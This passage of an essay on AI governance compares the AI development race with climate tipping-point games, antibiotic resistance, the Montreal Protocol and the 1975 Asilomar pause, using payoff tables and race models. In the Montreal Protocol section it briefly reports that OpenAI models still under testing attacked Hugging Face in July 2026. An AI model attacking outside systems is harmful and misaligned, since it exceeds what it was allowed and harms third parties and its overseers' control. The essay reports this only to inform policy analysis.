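By the same arithmetic, if the threshold lies in a range *W* chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds €1 only when *W* is less than about 16, so the players would need to know the threshold at least that precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Four groups in ten avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160.

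In reality, scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds only after years of delay. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this by adding a warning to Milinski's game. Their 240 players, at the University of Western Australia, had A$40 each. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% of groups paid in $120, the average threshold. Some groups learned after five rounds that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and 70% of those groups reached $120. A vaguer warning, that it lay between $84 and $156, hardly helped.

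With only ten groups in each condition, the gap between 70% and 30% could be due to chance, although the precise warning clearly raised contributions. Only a fifth of the groups that received the warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

Some proposals for AI rely on a similar threshold, a level of capability that developers agree not to pass without better safeguards. Nobody can currently place that level within 10%, and experts disagree about whether a sudden danger exists. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that fear of a threshold alone would restrain developers. Barrett and Dannenberg instead recommend changing what each country gains or loses, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out of an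 agreement. Climate treaties have also tried to change those payoffs, with limited success.

### Three payoff tables

The tables below use invented numbers to show how the choice to build AI quickly differs from the older problems. Each table gives player A's payoffs, and player B faces the same choice. In the first table, a country that cuts its emissions gives up 3 and prevents 2 in damage to each of the two countries.

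| Emissions | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1 | −1 |
| **A does not cut** | 2 | 0 |

In the second, a hospital that prescribes antibiotics freely, including to patients who may not need them, gains 3 from quicker and easier treatment. The resulting resistance lowers both hospitals' payoffs by 2.

| Antibiotics | B restrains use | B prescribes freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains use** | 0 | −2 |
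| **A prescribes freely** | 1 | −1 |

Both tables show the same prisoner's dilemma, in which A is better off by 1 if it does not restrain itself, whatever B does.

In the third table, two AI developers earn 5 each if both take time over safety. A developer that races while the other is careful wins a prize of 12. If either races, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 20, so each has an expected loss of 10.

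| Advanced AI | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| **A races** | 12 − 10 = 2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |

If A ignores the catastrophe, or expects only other people to suffer it, racing is better by 7 when B is careful and by 3 when B races. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation to race is much larger than in the other two tables. If A counts the catastrophe and B is careful, A gets 5 from caution and only 2 from racing. If B races, A still does better by racing. Each developer therefore wants to be careful if it can trust the other to be careful, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a known threshold. If the prize is 20 instead of 12, racing against a careful rival is worth 10 even after the expected loss, so both developers race again.

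*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men risk nothing by saying this while nobody expects their rivals to stop, so their statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

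*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more bleakly, that players race however large the catastrophe is. The right-hand column of the AI table helps explain how this can happen. If B is going to race anyway, A faces the same expected loss of 10 whether or not it joins in, so the loss cannot influence A's choice, even if it were 1,000. But this depends on the table's assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If A's entry raised the expected loss from 10 to 14, A would get −11 from racing and −10 from caution, so it would do better to stay out.

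The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that climate change and overfishing become easier to deal with as the damage grows, because defecting brings smaller benefits and countries can respond to one another over many years. On this view, advanced AI would remain a prisoner's dilemma because using it depletes nothing, its dangers are hard to see, and the first to build it might secure a permanent lead. The larger prize in AI is an important difference, but the post is too optimistic about the climate. Greater damage makes collective emissions cuts more valuable, but a single country may still gain more by leaving the cuts to others. AI developers also compete repeatedly, with each new model, and can respond to one another unless and until one secures a permanent lead.

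The post concedes that the prize may be an illusion, because a developer that races is more likely to lose control of what it builds and would then suffer the catastrophe along with everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues on similar grounds that racing is not in a country's own interest, and adds that it makes rivals more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on superintelligence. This would require leaders to believe that they share the danger, and a leader who is confident of controlling the technology will consider only the prize.

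### A model of the race

In the tables, players either race or do not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* equals 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

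Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and the extra risk it takes on those occasions costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

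*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams multiply or become more hostile. It rises with *μ*, because skill then matters more than haste.

The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
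|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes this race more dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between teams, *e*, reduces the 60% risk in the first row to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but a larger field can be safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

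The formulas are more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk of disaster than for estimating that risk, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. In the model, each team also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to its rivals, make an agreement or slow down after an accident, and no government can intervene. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model makes a disaster equally bad for every team. Han et al.'s *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. That assumption suits a faulty product that ruins its maker, but not a catastrophe that affects everyone.

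The result about information changes when developers can respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms share a growing risk of disaster, and each can stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point at which it would want to stop if the other already had. A firm can safely stop there because it knows the other will follow. If firms learn of each other's stops after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster strikes. But openness can also backfire, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop may prefer to wait for it.

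In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, firms can pause and restart. They only race when the risk is low, and they slow down without any government making them when it is high. In between, both outcomes are possible, so two equally dangerous races could end differently depending on what each firm expected of the other. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide the capabilities of unreleased models, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams could use information about rivals' capabilities only to judge how much safety to give up. The later models describe today's developers better, since these companies watch one another and adjust their plans. However, the models include only two firms and leave out safety work that a developer could speed up by spending more.

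### Is AI harder to coordinate than arms control?

In December 2025, the software engineer Ali Dasdan published a framework that ranks AI as the hardest of ten coordination problems. The ranking gives each problem five grades, each worth 10 (low), 100 (medium), 1,000 (high) or 10,000 (extreme). A problem's index is the fifth root of the product of its grades. In a revised version, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) also judges AI less favorable than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions.

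| | Number of actors | Harm to others | Incentive to defect | Collective loss | Difficulty of enforcement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Antibiotics** | Extreme | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 398 |
| **Climate change** | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| **Nuclear-age security** | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| **Advanced AI** | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |

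Dasdan grades AI and climate change differently in only two columns, the incentive to defect and the difficulty of enforcement, and AI gets "extreme" in both. For the incentive to defect, Dasdan assumes that whoever falls behind in AI can never recover, which is plausible only if the winner takes everything. For enforcement, he assumes that nobody can verify what developers are doing, which is more convincing for software than for the large data centers used to train the most capable models. Changing both grades to "high" lowers AI's score to 1,585. Keeping them but counting only the few frontier developers, which would make the number of actors "low", gives the same score.

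The gap is this large because each grade is worth ten times the one below. If each were worth only twice the one below, AI would score about 1.5 times as much as climate change instead of four times. A larger collective loss also raises the index, although Dasdan acknowledges that it can make cooperation easier by giving every player more to lose. The arms control comparison benefits from hindsight. When the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, an assessor could have given nuclear weapons equally discouraging grades.

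Computer proof checkers have verified the framework's theorems, but the theorems establish only what follows if the framework's conditions hold. Dasdan says that the grades are his own judgments and that he has argued for, but not derived, the claim that racing is always a developer's best choice. He accepts that developers might prefer restraint if they could trust one another, in which case his main theorem would not rule out cooperation.

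One of his results shows how much monitoring might achieve. Suppose the two developers in the AI table play repeatedly, ignore the catastrophe and agree to be careful until someone is caught racing, after which both race forever. Cheating gains 7 once, and getting caught lowers the cheat's payoff by 2 in every later round. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, those later losses add up to 18. The agreement then holds if inspectors have at least a 39% chance of catching a cheat each time. Imperfect inspections can therefore be enough, but the threat of retaliation won't deter a developer that can win outright before the next round.

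### From students to governments and companies

The experiments are most reliable for comparing conditions. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to conditions at random, so the uncertain threshold very probably caused cooperation to collapse. The calculation behind that collapse also applies to any actor that weighs its own costs and benefits. But the students' success rate of eight in ten is not a good estimate of how often governments would succeed.

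Selfish players would have bought no chips when the threshold was uncertain, yet the students bought 77 on average. Many bought only the ten cheap ones, which cost them €1 in total. People will evidently help a group when it costs them little. A company deciding whether to delay a product worth billions faces a much higher cost, and its managers answer to shareholders.

Governments can also sign binding agreements, inspect one another and punish cheats, which the students could not do. Some governments are powerful enough to make a large difference alone, whereas the students all had equal resources. Governments have to satisfy voters and industries at home, which may make concessions harder.

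The biggest difference from AI development is that neither Milinski's game nor Barrett and Dannenberg's offered a prize for getting ahead of the others. Students who contributed less kept more of their own money but gained no power over the rest of the group. The results therefore bear more directly on sharing the cost of safety research than on a race for advanced AI. Barrett and Dannenberg also kept the loss mild by giving every student a separate €20 so that nobody would leave with less money than they came with.

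## The ozone treaty: a diffuse risk brought under control

Barrett and Dannenberg advised governments to change what each country gains or loses by cooperating. Governments had already done this to protect the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and they later agreed to pay poorer countries' costs. Every country has now ratified the treaty, and production of the chemicals that most damage the ozone layer has almost stopped. Some people who hope for a treaty on AI therefore see the Montreal Protocol as a more encouraging precedent than Kyoto or Paris.

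### How refrigerants destroy ozone

The ozone layer lies mostly 15 to 30 kilometers above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. For decades, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases do not burn and are barely toxic. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so air currents spread them around the world and carry them up to the ozone layer. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

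Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica, where hardly anyone has used CFCs. NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there. Clouds form in that air, and chlorine reacts with the cloud particles in ways that speed up the destruction of ozone.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974. In March 1985, governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna, which the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* calls a "stepping stone" because it did not require direct action. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling steeply every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two and a half years after the framework convention. Climate negotiators later took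 about twice as long to get from their convention to the Kyoto Protocol.

### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol originally covered five CFCs and three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to halve their CFCs by the end of the century. The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A limit on production alone would have let a country close its factories and import the same chemicals. Developing countries that used very little had ten extra years to comply.

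Halving CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer, but the parties could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They agreed in 1990 to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. If they cannot reach consensus on such an adjustment, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the result binds even the countries that voted against it. Under the 1987 text, the majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so small countries could not outvote all the large ones. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country may decline to ratify. The parties base these decisions partly on a scientific assessment that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years.

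The treaty also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and its customers, and the risk grew as more countries joined. The ban did not apply to an outside country that could show it was obeying the limits. This exemption made the ban a more credible incentive than the American chip restrictions on China, which offered no equivalent.

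China and India still hesitated to join because they expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Scott Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership, but the fund arrived at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

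The fund still operates, though with less money than its advisers wanted. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Nearly half of that was unspent money from earlier years.

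Countries can also ask for exemptions for uses that are essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and have no practical alternative. The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which contained CFCs for years after refrigerators no longer did. Because the parties reviewed each request, a few difficult uses did not delay the whole phase-out.

A broader exception, for chemicals that factories use up in making other products (feedstocks), has caused more trouble. The treaty does not limit feedstocks because experts expected only about 0.5% to leak and thought their use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6%, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) adds that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues calculate that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about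 seven years. An AI treaty might make a similar mistake if it exempted models that companies use only internally. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still being tested.

### What the treaty achieved

The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Under current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates come from the 2022 assessment. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

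Recovery is slow because the old gases are still in the air, and weather can hide it in any one year. The 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest since the early 1990s, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. A scientist who measured the hole estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

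Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty has lasted partly because its members could fix problems that their own solutions caused. In 2016 they met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the treaty to cut HFCs as well. Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world HFC production peaked in 2023 and that almost all the parties to the amendment have met their first targets. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that countries are still phasing out an earlier group of substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do.

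### Catching illegal CFC-11 from the air

CFC-11 was once widely used to make foam insulation. Every country was supposed to have stopped producing it for such uses by 2010, and countries reported almost no production. Scientists could check those reports by measuring the amount of CFC-11 in the air.

In round numbers, the atmosphere held 5 million tons of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 2% of it, or 100,000 tons, each year. Without new emissions, the total would have fallen by 100,000 tons a year. If it fell by only 40,000 tons, 60,000 tons must have entered the air. Old foam and refrigerators leak, so some emissions were expected, but they should have declined as these products disappeared.

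In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tons, or a quarter, after 2012. Their measurements pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who admitted using the chemical. In 2019 another team used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the global increase, and possibly more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China increased inspections, closed illegal plants and tightened controls on the raw materials. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase.

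Nobody needed China's permission to collect this evidence, but measurements alone cannot make a government act. China had already banned CFC-11, so outsiders were asking it to enforce its own law against small manufacturers. A government that had ordered the production itself might have responded differently.

Monitoring also has gaps. Scientists could not trace the whole increase to particular places because many regions have no suitable stations nearby. They now face a similar problem with HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, because the air contains more of it than countries' reported emissions account for. The parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis, but at the same meeting they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The existing network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery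 advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Similarly, few companies build the leading AI models, and even fewer make the most advanced chips, so governments could regulate much of the AI industry by regulating a few firms. But controls on producers would work better for future models than for those already published, because published models stay in circulation, whereas factories that used CFCs had to keep buying them.

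In 1987, substitutes for CFCs were close, though not ready for every use. Chemical companies had studied alternatives in the 1970s and said they could develop them within several years if regulation created a market. Chemists could estimate how much ozone a new gas would destroy before anyone sold it. DuPont could expect to profit from the replacements. For advanced AI, developers and regulators have no agreed safe substitute and no test that can certify one. Narrower systems could do some of the same work, such as reading medical scans, but companies want systems that can do many kinds of work. If researchers found a reliable way to make such systems safe, the company that owned it might support strict rules, as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs.

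The ozone hole gave the public a visible shock. When governments signed the treaty, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, but anyone could see the measurements, and the hole came back every spring. AI incidents have not had this effect, and even the attack on Hugging Face left people disagreeing about what it showed. A larger accident might settle the argument, but the worst accidents people fear would leave no time to negotiate afterward.

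The United States, the biggest emitter, also had good reason to act alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If no other country joined, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. These figures depend on guesses about future generations, but the limits would have been worthwhile even if the benefits were only a tenth of the estimate. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

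Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The United States would gain from preventing accidents at its own companies, so it has reason to adopt some safeguards whatever other countries do. But if it paused development and others did not, it could lose its lead and still suffer from an accident abroad. Acting alone on CFCs did not carry this strategic risk, because a country that kept making refrigerants could not use them to dominate its rivals.

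Finally, AI leaves no signal in the air. Heat and power use can reveal a large data center, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or running an ordinary service. Inspectors could count every chip and still learn little about the safeguards on a model. They would therefore need access to records and computers, which a government can refuse.

### Borrowing the design

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the Montreal Protocol as their example of successful cooperation and find both lessons and warnings in climate policy. They credit the treaty's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial arrangements that made it fair to poorer countries. They suggest that AI agreements could also compensate countries or companies that safety rules put at a disadvantage. But they warn that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors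 and affects competition more immediately, so governments may need new kinds of institutions.

The Stimson Center, an American research institute, draws lessons from the treaty for cyberspace, and *What can the Montreal Protocol teach us about managing antimicrobial resistance?* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, 2024) does so for antibiotics. An online essay, *the success and failure of the montreal protocol*, asks why governments do not simply copy the treaty to solve climate change. Much of the answer is that CFCs were used in a limited range of products, while fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy. AI is becoming more like fossil fuels as more businesses come to depend on it.

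A comment on Dlal's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good, makes a blunter objection. It calls ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few factories and simple substitutes, and therefore a misleading guide to AI. A reply points out that the solution still took international cooperation, and that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of leading companies in one country. This overlooks China, whose best published models are only months behind. The treaty's success is indeed weak evidence about the chances of an AI treaty. But the ozone problem looked harder in 1987, when many manufacturers had no replacement for CFCs and governments could agree only to halve them.

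The treaty's design may be more useful for governing AI than its record. Its members voted to end CFC production earlier than planned, and governments could use the same kind of vote to lower the computation cutoffs in AI proposals as training methods improve. They would first have to agree on how to count the votes. A majority under the ozone treaty once had to represent at least half of consumption. If a majority on AI had to represent at least half of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block any change, because it has about three-quarters of the power in the largest known clusters. If each country had one vote, the United States and China would probably not join.

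## Genetic engineering research: scientists who paused their own work

The Montreal Protocol restrained the chemical industry through governments. Biologists who worked with genes had acted more directly in 1974 by asking one another to stop certain experiments until they knew more about the dangers. Their colleagues around the world complied. The conference that ended the pause, held at Asilomar on the California coast, became the usual example of experts restraining themselves, and people who worry about AI have borrowed from it twice.

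### How the pause began

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumors in hamsters. Mertz described the plan on a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). But he could not say for certain that his staff were safe, and the experiment never went ahead.

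Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy genes from other species. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, wrote an open letter that the journal Science published in July 1974.

In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. They advised only caution with a third type. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They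 admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would be lost because of the delay. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### What the conference decided and what it left out

The Asilomar conference took place from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) counts 155 participants, including 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers mostly invited people who were doing genetic engineering research, planned to do it or knew about its hazards. A few lawyers also came. One recalled, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for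 the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that his job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if an organism escaped and hurt people. The historian Matthew Cobb adds that there were few women, almost everyone was white and nobody came from China or the global South, and in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) he also mentions researchers from large companies such as Merck and General Electric.

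The participants agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched its estimated risk. The conference statement, published that June as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Ordinary laboratory hygiene, such as wearing lab coats and not eating |
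| Low | Restricted access and safety cabinets as well |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps particles in, and organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste |

The statement called for postponing some experiments, including those with highly dangerous microbes, because no existing precautions seemed good enough. It also recommended strict standards at first, which scientists could relax or tighten as they learned more. On the last day, the participants reviewed a draft section by section and voted by a show of hands. A large majority supported the main recommendation.

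They could agree in four days partly because they had narrowed the subject. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out two topics, the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the technology. The question of weapons seemed settled. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference. But the Soviet Union had recently started a large secret weapons program in violation of the treaty, and according to Cobb, members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The biologists kept their voluntary promise while a major power was breaking the treaty. Neither arrangement had inspectors, so the difference probably lay in what each group stood to gain by cheating.

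The organizers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Signer proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and the organizers did not invite him.

Commerce was the most awkward omission. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application before the conference and feared that publicity would derail the safety discussion. Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but he refused to discuss it. Most participants did not know that two of the people who had called for caution might have a financial interest in what happened next. Cohen said at the time that he would not profit personally.

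### The guidelines and their relaxation

The NIH announced its guidelines in June 1976. They kept the four levels of physical containment and added three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them. *Pathogen Security* notes that the guidelines covered all such work at any institution that received federal money for it, and that others later adopted them. Congress debated several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

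The NIH could also change the guidelines without new legislation. Experience with engineered genes soon suggested that the danger was small, and the agency began to relax the rules in late 1978. Laboratories around the world still use Asilomar's system of matching precautions to risk, in the form of graded biosafety levels.

The guidelines worked less well once there was money to be made. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used biological material that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the breach in February but kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. The breach became public only after rumors reached a reporter. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the university wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic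 not to know the NIH rules."

Private companies had to follow the guidelines only if they took federal grants. This mattered little in 1976, but businesses soon accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA use, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025).

### Three ways to remember Asilomar

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three competing accounts of the conference. One describes it as a model of responsible self-government, another as a needless disruption of science, and the third as an exclusive and self-serving attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

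Good evidence supports the first account. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had been hurt, and delayed their own work. They did so in front of journalists, which made the promise harder to abandon quietly. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes their public acceptance of responsibility as an act in itself, not just a description of one. The rules that followed allowed useful research to continue, and people with diabetes now use insulin made by engineered microbes.

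James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, became the best-known advocate of the second account. He heckled at Asilomar that nobody could even measure the risks, and thought everyone should get on with their experiments. The feared epidemics never came. Because of the rules, one group of researchers had to go to a high-security laboratory in Britain, and the public quarrel over the rules lasted about five years. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, later wrote that the scientists had put at risk the freedom their work depended on. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes angry town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court.

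However, the absence of a disaster does not show that the precautions were a mistake. In 1974 nobody knew whether the danger was real, and delaying two types of experiment for seven months was a minor burden compared with even a small chance of a new infectious disease. The stricter rules of the following years were more burdensome, but they did not prevent progress. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided them by building an artificial insulin gene instead of copying a natural one, and its scientists had bacteria making insulin by 1978.

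The third account is mainly about who made the decisions. It comes from "Taking responsibility: Asilomar and its legacy", an essay by the sociologist and historian Benjamin Hurlbut published in Science in January 2025. In the extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that the conference matters less for its rules than for making a kind of self-regulation respectable, in which scientists took charge of the risks and expected trust in return. Hurlbut thinks the public may go along with this for a while, but that it has bred distrust in the long run.

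Some of the evidence comes from Berg himself, who later wrote that the scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The patent and the treatment of Signer also fit this account. So does an open letter to the conference in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, said that nobody should make such decisions without the public.

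But the scientists did not keep control for long. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should be allowed to do the research in his crowded city. The city council then imposed its own moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board met twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists. It decided the work could go ahead under rules stricter than the federal ones, and the council made those rules law in February 1977. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* therefore treats Asilomar as a small part of a much longer public negotiation.

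The scientists had feared that public involvement would cripple their research, but Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Scheffler found that companies came to value the local rules because the rules made clear what companies had to do and allowed investors to plan. About 90 communities in the Boston area had such rules by 2024. Cambridge's industry also succeeded for other reasons, above all the city's two universities, but the example is evidence against the idea that ordinary people will ban whatever they do not understand.

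Many of the original organizers later accepted part of the criticism. At a meeting in 2000 to mark the conference's 25th anniversary, participants concluded that the old model no longer suited biotechnology because opinions had hardened and too many scientists had commercial interests.

The 50th anniversary meeting, in February 2025, tried to include people the first had left out. About 300 people came from six continents, among them social scientists, artists, Indigenous representatives, and supporters and critics of genetically modified crops. This time the agenda included weapons. Nobody expected everyone to agree on one statement, so the organizers published any text that at least a tenth of the participants endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports 27 such texts.

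The old disagreements continued despite wider participation. A critic writing for GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified organisms, complained that some of the scientists there rejected governance altogether and wanted to "move as fast as possible". Cobb enjoyed the meeting more but noticed that it hardly touched human genetic engineering or research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He also thought it was too broad to reach a decision like the one in 1975. AI governance involves technical questions, which a small group of experts can settle quickly, and questions about who should benefit from the technology, which such a group has no special authority to decide.

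### The AI principles and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar in January 2017. The attendees produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments that included sharing the benefits of AI widely, keeping humans in control and not cutting corners on safety to beat competitors. Thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who lead two of the main frontier developers.

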